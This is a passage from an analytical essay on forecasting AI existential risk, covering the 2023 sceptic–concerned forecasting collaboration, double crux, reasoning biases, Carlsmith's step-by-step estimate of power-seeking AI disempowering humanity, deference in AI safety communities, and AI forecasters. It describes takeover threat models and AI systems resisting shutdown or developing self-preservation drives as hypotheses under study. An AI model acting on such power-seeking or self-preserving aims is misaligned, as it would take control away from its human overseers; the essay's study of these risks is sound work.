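A sceptic with a very low estimate of the risk can't consistently think any crux is likely to raise it much. At 0.1%, a sceptic can give at most a 10% chance of one day being at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. Whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, for example, made no difference to the median person in either group. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if world growth exceeded 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign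 that people had learned to control it.

The conditional estimates are fragile. Participants answered one question in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version: whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. If this happened, the median concerned person would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% in the short version but 17% in the long one. The same event raised their estimate of the risk in one version and lowered it in the other, so the 5% should not be treated as precise.

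### Different timing and different starting points

The third explanation, that the groups expect different things in the long run, has much better support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected AI to take a long time to master the last few per cent of tasks, robots to lag behind software, and societies to restrict or delay the use of powerful systems.

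Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in people's well-being. The median probabilities were:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The two groups' forecasts over a thousand years are fairly close, at 30% and 40%. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing. But nobody has a record of accurate forecasts centuries ahead, so the agreement may mean only that both groups were guessing. The groups also remain far apart on the worst outcomes before 2100. Their median forecasts for AI deliberately causing extinction by then were 0.02% and 12%.

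The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Both accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old will soon die out, while the concerned group thinks it is the claim that humans will survive alongside something much more intelligent, given how many large animals disappeared when humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. There was already evidence of a general difference in the tournament, where people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war.

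Each group also trusted its own kind of authority. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend would say their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly saw such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence and did not plan simply to copy their peers.

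### Double crux

Double crux, one of the techniques that CFAR teaches, has a similar aim. Two people first state exactly what they disagree about. Each then looks for a belief that, if they gave it up, would change their mind about the main question. If they find a belief that both positions depend on and that they disagree about, they investigate it instead of the original question. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and someone who doesn't might find that both their views depend on whether AI systems will resist being shut down.

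Double crux requires both people's positions to depend on the same belief, which the institute's measure does not. Unlike in that measure, it doesn't matter how likely either person is to give the belief up. The METR question is nearly a double crux. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% and would also worry many of the concerned participants. The question scored poorly for the sceptics only because they gave a positive finding a 1% chance.

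CFAR's follow-up studies measured the effects of whole workshops, so they can't show whether double crux works. The 2023 collaboration tested something similar under good conditions, with moderators, paid participants and weeks of effort, and its results are discouraging. The two groups' lists of top cruxes did not overlap, except for questions about whether their own peers would change their minds. Two people may therefore search honestly for a shared crux and fail because none exists.

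Double crux may work better where people can collect new evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had learned when its theory held and when it didn't. Those researchers could run a study together, while the participants in the AI project could only exchange arguments about the future, so it is less surprising that their beliefs barely changed. Double crux could still help people find where they disagree, which the AI project did well.

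### Cruxes since 2023

Most of the listed questions resolve in 2030, but one has probably resolved already. The question was whether AI would solve new mathematics problems by then, and the median probability was 20% among sceptics and 10% in the concerned group. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 almost certainly counts, unless the detailed criteria exclude it. It would have surprised both groups, but their own answers imply that it should barely change their risk estimates. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures were 0.12% and 0.10%.

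METR's reports of rapidly growing time horizons don't resolve the question about self-copying AI, which requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities, not just that they can do long software tasks. It may be hard to tell when that condition is met. A commenter on the project summary that the Forecasting Research Institute posted on LessWrong asks whether an AI has to start spare copies of itself or break into secured private computers, which is much harder.

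The sceptics' crux was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would give extinction at least a 5% chance in 2030. The superforecasters on LEAP have raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040, but this doesn't settle the crux, because someone can expect AI to be the most important technology of the century and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Whom to trust

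The argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have beaten other forecasters for years and have no stake in the answer, whereas many specialists chose their field because they were already worried. But nearly all of that record concerns questions that resolved within two years. On the AI questions that have resolved, superforecasters did worse than experts because they expected too little change, and the same habit would make them underestimate the risk of a sudden catastrophe. Skilled forecasters also disagree about the risk, since several of the concerned participants in the 2023 project had strong public records on short-run questions. Graduates of forecasting courses have even less claim to authority on extinction, because training explains only a small part of superforecasters' accuracy.

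Specialists know how AI systems work and where they fail, and they were less surprised by recent progress, which is a good reason to prefer their forecasts of what AI will be able to do. But whether those abilities lead to extinction also depends on governments, armies, companies and how hard it is to kill people in remote places, and knowing how to train a model gives no special insight into those. Specialists also disagree too much to be followed as a group. At the start of the 2023 project, the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 4% to 65%. Even on more ordinary questions about AI progress, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, with the rest coming from uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

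The case for trusting neither is the strongest of the three. Rosenberg and colleagues write that "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well", referring to forecasts of technological change over such long periods. Neither group has a track record on this kind of question, and answers can vary enormously with the question's format. The reply is that people still have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and ignoring the risk amounts to treating it as zero, which neither group believes. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people means about 30 million expected deaths.

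Averaging the two groups' forecasts isn't fully neutral, because the result depends on the method. In 2023, the sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The simple average is about 10%, which is halfway between them in percentage points, but half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. Averaging the odds geometrically, as Rosenberg and colleagues did to combine two people's probabilities for a crux, gives 1.7%, which is roughly midway in terms of ratios. Forecasting records don't show which method is better for a question like this, so anyone who wants a single number has to choose a method on grounds other than the forecasters' skill.

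## How reasoning skill can raise confidence without accuracy

People with greater cognitive ability are slightly more likely than others to think they are less biased than average, and differences in actual bias do not explain this. There is weaker evidence that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend what they already believe, which would be more worrying. Training also encourages people to give explicit probabilities and split arguments into steps. Both habits are useful, but they can make a guess about AI risk look more solid than it is.

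### The bias blind spot

People notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. One explanation is that they judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their behaviour. A manager who hires an attractive candidate remembers weighing her qualifications and can't recall her looks influencing him, while his colleagues see only whom he hired.

In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether cognitive ability protects people from this blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes the study. Participants read about biases such as anchoring and rated how strongly they and the average person showed each one. Those who reported higher college entrance scores or scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking had larger blind spots. People with a larger blind spot for a bias were generally no less prone to it.

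Mandel and colleagues repeated the comparison using a reasoning test instead of self-reported scores. In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, better reasoners again had larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 each time. This relationship is weak, since the better reasoner in a randomly chosen pair would have the larger blind spot only about 56% of the time. In the second experiment, better reasoners were less prone to three of the six biases tested, but that did not account for their larger blind spots.

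The questions may also create part of the blind spot. Participants read that people in general show a bias, and then rate the average person. Many may just repeat what they have read, which gives them no information about themselves in particular. Mandel and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people rated their own parents about as unbiased as themselves.

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, found no link between the blind spot and intelligence, but found that people with larger blind spots adjusted less in response to advice. They asked 178 people to guess the weights of household objects, showed them another person's guess and let them revise their own. People with small blind spots moved 22% of the way towards the other guess, and people with large ones moved 16%.

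In another experiment by Scopelliti and colleagues, 297 people read either an article about the fundamental attribution error, with advice on avoiding it, or an unrelated article. The advice reduced bias less among people who rated themselves much less biased than others. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that believing oneself unbiased may be a barrier to training, but these people may have improved less because they had less to correct. Among those who read the unrelated article, people who rated themselves as biased as everyone else gave about 6.1 biased answers to nine test questions, while people who rated themselves 2.5 points less biased than others gave about 4.2. Among those who read the advice, both groups gave about 3.5.

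In Morewedge and colleagues' missing-neighbour experiment, the training game reduced the blind spot by 0.98 standard deviations immediately and 0.89 eight weeks later, while the training video reduced it by 0.49 both times. Few training effects last so well. But the experiment had no untrained group, and a blind spot score relies entirely on self-report. People who have just heard experts explain that everybody is biased know the modest answer and can give it without becoming any less sure of their opinions.

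People who overlook their own biases can dismiss opposing views about AI, whatever their own view is. Someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe may think sceptics lack imagination, and someone who gives 0.1% may think worried people have read too much science fiction. *Comparative Bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists biases that would make a LessWrong user exaggerate threats to human survival and biases that would make the same user play them down. It also complains that people seem to assume most others are biased against their position. That complaint is fair, and being able to name the biases on both sides doesn't show which are stronger.

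### Selective scepticism

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky warns that someone who knows many fallacies can find one in almost any argument she dislikes. He describes a man who, after learning that experts are often overconfident, decided to distrust them and assume that things would continue as they always had. The man then made an elaborate and doubtful prediction of his own without applying the same suspicion to it.

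Yudkowsky then told the same man about people who argue cleverly for whatever they want to believe. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being one of them, without pointing to any flaw in the argument. Yudkowsky calls this a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that works equally well against anything. He decided to teach people about selective scepticism before overconfidence, though he offers no test of whether the order helps.

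People on both sides of the debate about AI risk can raise an objection that may be sound against their opponents' reasoning but fail to apply it to their own. A sceptic can reject a detailed story of an AI takeover because each detail makes it less probable, then accept an equally detailed story of AI spreading slowly and safely through the economy. A worried person can say that sceptics underrate extinction because they have no memory of one, then let a vivid example of an AI system misbehaving in a test raise her own estimate too much.

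Apart from these anecdotes, Yudkowsky's evidence is a study by Taber and Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable people were more prone to judge political arguments by whether they agreed with them. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a LessWrong repost of the essay, thought mathematics would be much harder to misuse in this way. People can easily accuse an opponent of a bias, whether or not the accusation is true, and mathematics has no obvious equivalent.

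A well-known experiment suggested that people misuse mathematical skill too. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested how well 1,111 US adults reasoned with numbers, and then showed them the results of a fictional study. Some saw a trial of a skin cream, in a table like this one (with made-up figures):

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
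|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 200 | 70 |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 |

Of the people who used the cream, 74% got better, compared with 83% of those who did not. The cream can still seem to work, because 200 users got better, which is much more than the 70 users who got worse and also more than the 100 non-users who got better. As expected, numerate people were much better at spotting that the cream's users did worse.

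Other participants saw the same kind of table, relabelled to show whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Their answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Numerate people could produce this result by checking the percentages only when their first impression is unwelcome. Kahan and colleagues argue that this behaviour makes sense for the individual, because her opinion about guns has no effect on crime, but she can lose her friends' trust by holding the wrong one. They add that very few factual questions become tied to group loyalty in this way.

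Most attempts to repeat the experiment have not found the same pattern. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one earlier success, six failures and three mixed results. That count may slightly overstate the failures. One of the six, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), a study of 746 Western Europeans, reports that it did reproduce the effect but found no greater polarisation among numerate people. Two of the original researchers, Kahan and Peters, objected that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures.

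Stagnaro and colleagues answered that objection with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original study, and five political issues. People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not the result suited them. On gun control, a result that suited people's politics raised accuracy by 19 points in the less numerate half and by only 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original finding, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

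This is good evidence that skill with numbers doesn't usually make people more partisan. It is also evidence that skill doesn't remove the bias, since numerate people favoured welcome results as much as anyone across the five issues. Neither experiment trained anybody, so a course could have a different effect. The tables also had a right answer that a skilled person could calculate, whereas a skilled person thinking about AI in 2040 can always look for one more objection. Yudkowsky's worry about arguments of that kind could therefore be correct even if the worry about numeracy is mostly wrong.

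One safeguard before using an objection is to ask whether it would seem as strong if the argument it targets supported the opposite conclusion. This is a form of considering the opposite.

### What a stated probability of doom leaves out

People who work on AI risk often ask one another for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A number has advantages over a phrase such as "a serious risk". Two people can see that their estimates differ by a factor of ten, a group can average its members' answers, and someone who writes down 10% today can check next year whether she has changed her mind. The Good Judgment Project's course seems to have helped mainly by making people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. However, its volunteers also learned the outcomes and their scores. Nobody gets a score for p(doom), so a person can repeat the same number for years and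 grow used to it without learning whether it is accurate.

A person's p(doom) doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. Suppose Anna and Ben both say 10%. Anna has considered many kinds of evidence and can't think of a likely discovery that would move her far. Ben thinks two theories of how AI systems acquire goals are equally likely to be right, and he puts the risk at 19% under one and 1% under the other. If an experiment settled which theory was right, Ben would move to 19% or 1%, while Anna might stay at 10%. Ben therefore has much more reason to pay for the experiment.

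It also doesn't show what "doom" means. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median was 7.6% for a wide set of bad outcomes by 2100, and the concerned group's was 20% for an existential catastrophe. Comparing those two figures hides how much the groups disagreed, because their answers about existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. An estimate also depends on its deadline and on whether it assumes that somebody will build very advanced AI.

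These gaps can make the risk seem higher or lower than a person believes it is. Listeners may take a large number based on a broad definition to be about extinction, or a small number based on a narrow definition to mean that AI is safe. Rounding has the same effect. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 but uses only whole percentages has to say either zero or 1%, which is a hundred times too high. A p(doom) is much more useful with a definition, a date and a range of values that the person could imagine holding after another year of evidence.

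### Arguments with many steps

If an outcome requires six steps and each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is about 53%. Writing down a probability for each step is therefore a good way to avoid overestimating the likelihood of a detailed story.

The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan, that understand their situation and that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which compares its own claims with his premises, lists scientific research, military strategy and persuasion among those tasks. He gave these probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming that the ones above it are true:

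| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

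The product of these is about 5%. Carlsmith published that figure in April 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

The revision is less dramatic than it looks, because small changes to several premises can together change the result a lot. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five premises by 10 percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 30%, 40% or 50%, so the answer of 5% is much less exact than the multiplication makes it look. The breakdown is still useful because it shows readers where they disagree. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first premise 95% likely, and accepts the other numbers, can calculate a total of about 7.5%.

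Splitting an outcome into steps can also make its probability too low. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and this is hard to do consistently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance. Otherwise each has a 65% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each step on its own has an 80% chance, and multiplying gives 26%. The true probability is:

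0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶ ≈ 41%

If the first few steps happened, that would be evidence that AI is hard to control, so the later steps should have had higher probabilities. Carlsmith rightly asks for conditional probabilities, but a person can write them down and still underestimate how much the earlier steps should raise her estimates for the later ones.

Reluctance to give high probabilities makes the error worse. If six steps each deserve a probability of 97%, their product is 83%. Someone who thinks 97% sounds overconfident and gives each step 90% will get 53%. Calibration training that lowers people's confidence in all their estimates could encourage this habit.

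A list of steps also describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith says there are many other ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, so his 5% estimate excludes part of the total risk. If the other routes had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the total would be nearly 10%. An AI system could also gain power without one of the steps listed as required.

Arguments with many steps can produce high estimates of AI risk as well as low ones. The estimate tends to be low when the steps are things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. But a worried person can instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to stay in control, such as companies noticing dangerous behaviour in time and governments agreeing on what to do about it. If she gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them, she will conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 74%. That is probably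 too high, because a world that manages the first few steps well is more likely to manage the rest.

Anyone who estimates the risk step by step can catch some of these mistakes by estimating the chance of safety the same way. If six steps to catastrophe give 26%, and six steps to safety also give 26%, then neither list accounts for the remaining 48%.

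## Deference and shared views in AI safety communities

Many people in AI safety get some of their estimates from a few well-known researchers, but nobody appears to have measured whether this makes the field's forecasts less accurate. The sixth premise, that the communities that spread rationality training do not cancel its gain, is therefore mostly untested. There is good reason to worry about it, because a large group of careful people can know much less than one would expect from its size if they all rely on the same sources.

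### When averaging forecasts works

In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a bigger gain than any from the Good Judgment Project's course. Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones (*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, 2026), so the gain is smaller when forecasters make similar errors.

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the group's average error is:

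σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the forecasters are independent, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The group is therefore worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters:

| Size of group | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the typical correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as three independent ones, and adding 900 more makes almost no difference.

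The formula covers errors that make forecasts too high on some questions and too low on others. If everyone errs in the same direction on every question, adding more people does not remove that error from the average. Taking the median did not correct the tournament's AI forecasts because nearly everyone had expected too little progress.

A group can therefore gain more from a mediocre forecaster who makes different mistakes than from a good one who makes the same mistakes as everyone else, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Disagreement alone isn't enough, since someone who picks numbers at random will disagree with everybody without improving the group's forecast.

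### How sensible people can all follow the wrong lead

People can agree on a wrong answer even if each of them reasons well. In an information cascade, people sensibly follow those who spoke before them, so the group never learns what evidence the later speakers had.

Suppose a hundred people say in turn whether AI will have some new ability by 2030. They start out thinking that yes and no are equally likely. Each has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

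1. The first person's evidence points to yes, so she says yes.
2. The second person's evidence also points to yes, so he says yes. If it had pointed to no, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and he would have gone with his own.
3. The third person's evidence points to no. But she can work out that the first two both had evidence for yes, which outweighs hers by two to one, so she says yes.
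4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so her answer tells him nothing. He also has two pieces of evidence for yes from the others and only one of his own, so he says yes too. Everyone after him does the same.

All hundred people now agree, but their agreement is based on the evidence of only two. The first two will both be wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, the third person is in the same position as the first and the process starts again. Counting those cases, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If everyone had written down an answer based on their own evidence before hearing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000.

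Nobody in this example makes a mistake, so training people to reason better would not prevent the agreement, but the training could help them see how little evidence the agreement provides. A newcomer who hears a hundred people say yes should be about 84% sure rather than nearly certain.

Real conversations are usually better than this because people also give reasons. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warns that reasons can make it hard to notice deference, which means adopting an estimate because of who holds it. Someone who hears a respected researcher say that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons may believe that the reasons persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the researcher. The commenter adds that people seldom hear the counterarguments, because other people have already filtered the arguments that reach them.

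### Whom people defer to

That comment appears under Sam Clarke's October 2022 post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted a date for advanced AI had worked it out themselves, and that most of the community's beliefs might come from about ten people. If so, someone who hears the same date from thirty acquaintances will think they have much more evidence than they do. Clarke also worried that people who talk mainly to one another would converge on similar dates without good reason.

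Another commenter gives an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told them that AI was about to pass some threshold. These people said they believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others who had heard it from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. The dozen people were right to trust Hassabis, but their agreement was no stronger evidence than his prediction alone.

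Clarke then ran a survey, reported in *Deference on AI timelines*, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. A middle group included Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

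This partly supports Clarke. Respondents mostly named the same few people, but many also said they relied on their own judgment. The survey probably overstates how many do, because anyone could answer it and people with views of their own had more reason to. People can also be embarrassed to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own. One forum user wrote that even when they thought they had their own opinion, dates they had heard from Cotra and Kokotajlo had largely shaped it. The people respondents named may also defer to each other or rely on the same assumptions.

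Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, so it is unclear whom people defer to now. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they have more hands-on experience with the most capable systems. Anyone who still defers to Cotra is therefore partly deferring to those engineers.

### Is the field insular?

A group of academic researchers argued in 2024 that people interested in effective altruism, threats to human survival and AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, which in their account reinforce one another. For example, a student might read a forum, decide to work on AI risk, join an AI company and then learn about safety from papers posted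 on the same forum.

Views could plausibly spread this way, but the researchers described the community's practices and did not measure whether members' opinions had become more alike or less accurate. Medicine also has journals, career advice and prizes, yet doctors' agreement about vaccines is not a sign of groupthink. The paper drew little discussion on LessWrong, where the only criticism under one link to it was that the introduction was hard to read and had no clear main point.

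*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. There was no consensus on what mistakes the AI safety community had made, but common answers included being too insular, not thinking independently enough and relying too much on theoretical arguments.

The same interviews also provide evidence that views in the field vary. Seven experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. However, the interviewer had chosen people partly for their range of opinions and asked them not to defer to others, and both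 choices would bring out disagreement. Everyone interviewed took the risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI took part.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared safety researchers with other AI specialists. About 1,090 people received the survey, and 111 responded, mostly academics. Their opinions tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and thought that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and were more worried. Shared views are therefore found among people who don't fear AI as well as those who do.

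Many respondents did not know the safety literature. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. (Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

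Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. It is at least as likely that people who are already worried read more about safety or learn the vocabulary from worried friends. Field also randomly assigned respondents to read a short article, either a warning about advanced AI or a news story that didn't mention such risks, and none of the articles clearly changed their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well and were still unconvinced.

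### When deferring helps

People in the same field may agree because they have seen the same good evidence. The respondents in the AI Digest survey were mostly worried about AI, and their forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. But shared evidence makes errors correlated, so agreement among a hundred people who have read the same excellent report is weaker confirmation than agreement among a hundred people who reached their views independently. Each of those readers may still be better informed than someone who has read nothing.

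Deferring to an expert can make each person's forecast more accurate but the group's forecast less accurate. Suppose 25 people estimate when AI will be able to do a certain job, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 years, while an expert's error has a standard deviation of 8 years. Anyone who copies the expert becomes much more accurate. But if the 25 people's errors are independent, the error of their average estimate has a standard deviation of only 4 years (20/√25), so the group's forecast gets worse if they all copy the expert.

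But if the 25 people already think alike, with a correlation of 0.3, their average is only as accurate as that of three independent forecasters and has a standard deviation of about 11 years. Copying the expert then improves the group's forecast too. Deference does the most harm in a varied group with useful information of its own, and much less in a group whose members have little to add.

People often defer too little, as they did in Scopelliti and colleagues' experiment on guessing weights. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AI advice* that when people were wrong and an AI system was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time.

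People who defer to experts still have to choose which ones. Following superforecasters gives weight to track records, and following the heads of AI companies gives weight to inside knowledge. The 2023 collaboration suggests that people choose according to what they already believe, since each side said it would be swayed mainly if the experts it already trusted changed their minds.

### Ways to protect independent judgment

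Forecasting before discussion would stop the cascade in the example, because everyone's evidence would count. The 2022 tournament did this, and Metaculus often hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens. Spiro cites earlier research showing that merely seeing other people's predictions can make a group's opinions less varied and its average less accurate. Discussion can still help, since the Good Judgment Project's teams were more accurate than people working alone. The best approach is probably to write down a forecast first and then exchange reasons.

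Looking at different evidence may also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes research in which AI systems given different evidence avoided herding and revised their answers more substantively than systems given the same evidence. Nobody appears to have tried this with people forecasting AI risk, though it would be easy to give each member of a group a different set of papers.

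Clarke advises people to say whom they defer to and how. A related practice is to report an independent impression, which is the estimate a person would give from their own assessment of the arguments, before adjusting for what others believe. It can still draw on other people's arguments if the person has assessed them.

Reporting impressions separately matters because how people should respond to agreement depends on whether they relied on the same evidence. Suppose Anna and Ben each start at 50% on some question, and each becomes 70% sure after looking at evidence. If their evidence is independent, they should multiply their odds. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so both should move to about 84%. If they read the same paper, both should stay at 70%. Anna can't tell which to do if Ben says only "70%".

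No experiment seems to have tested either practice. Both take almost no time, so they are worth trying anyway, but they may be hard to follow. A commenter on Clarke's post says that independent impressions and adjusted estimates get mixed together over time.

Paying critics is another option. The closest test is the 2023 collaboration, in which paid debate barely changed either side's estimates. Prizes for criticism have another weakness if community members choose the winners, because they may reward objections they already find reasonable.

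Bets and prediction markets reward people for disagreeing with the crowd when the crowd is wrong. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%, and someone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying it. Market prices and the combined forecasts on sites like Metaculus are hard to beat on questions that resolve soon, but they are a poor guide to extinction, because people who bet on it could not collect if they were right.

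A sceptic can get around that problem by paying a worried person now and getting the money back with interest if humanity survives. But the repayment depends on interest rates as well as the risk, so a small disagreement about interest rates could hide a large one about AI. Over the 14 years to 2040, charging 6% interest instead of 5% raises the repayment by about 14%, roughly as much as raising the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 13%.

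### AI systems as forecasters

People could now defer to AI forecasts too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The benchmark takes some questions from regularly updated data, such as stock prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

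Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and that AI systems have kept improving since. The company has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute lists the data's age among its caveats and planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026.

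Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems score well by copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price or crowd forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) replies in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters saw the prices too. By Dominus's calculation, repeating the price would have scored at least as well as 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard. Dominus's headline figure, that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price, uses a price ten days newer than the one they saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to showing they could improve on that newer price.

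The contests on Metaculus use fresh human forecasts. Wilson reports how the ten best AI systems scored against a team of professional forecasters, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters, although four of Metaculus's ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in summer 2026. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's professionals as well ahead of AI systems, which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

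AI forecasters seem to have inherited the human blind spot about AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before the Navier–Stokes solution.

### Asking the same few models

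If everyone consults the same models, each person could become more accurate while the group's errors become more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in their experiment with AI assistants, which took place in November 2023. They randomly assigned 991 people to use the assistant that gave good advice, the deliberately biased one, or a weaker one that gave no forecasts. Everyone then forecast six quantities, such as the number of flights on a certain day. These were the average errors, where lower is better:

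| | No forecasts | Good advice | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
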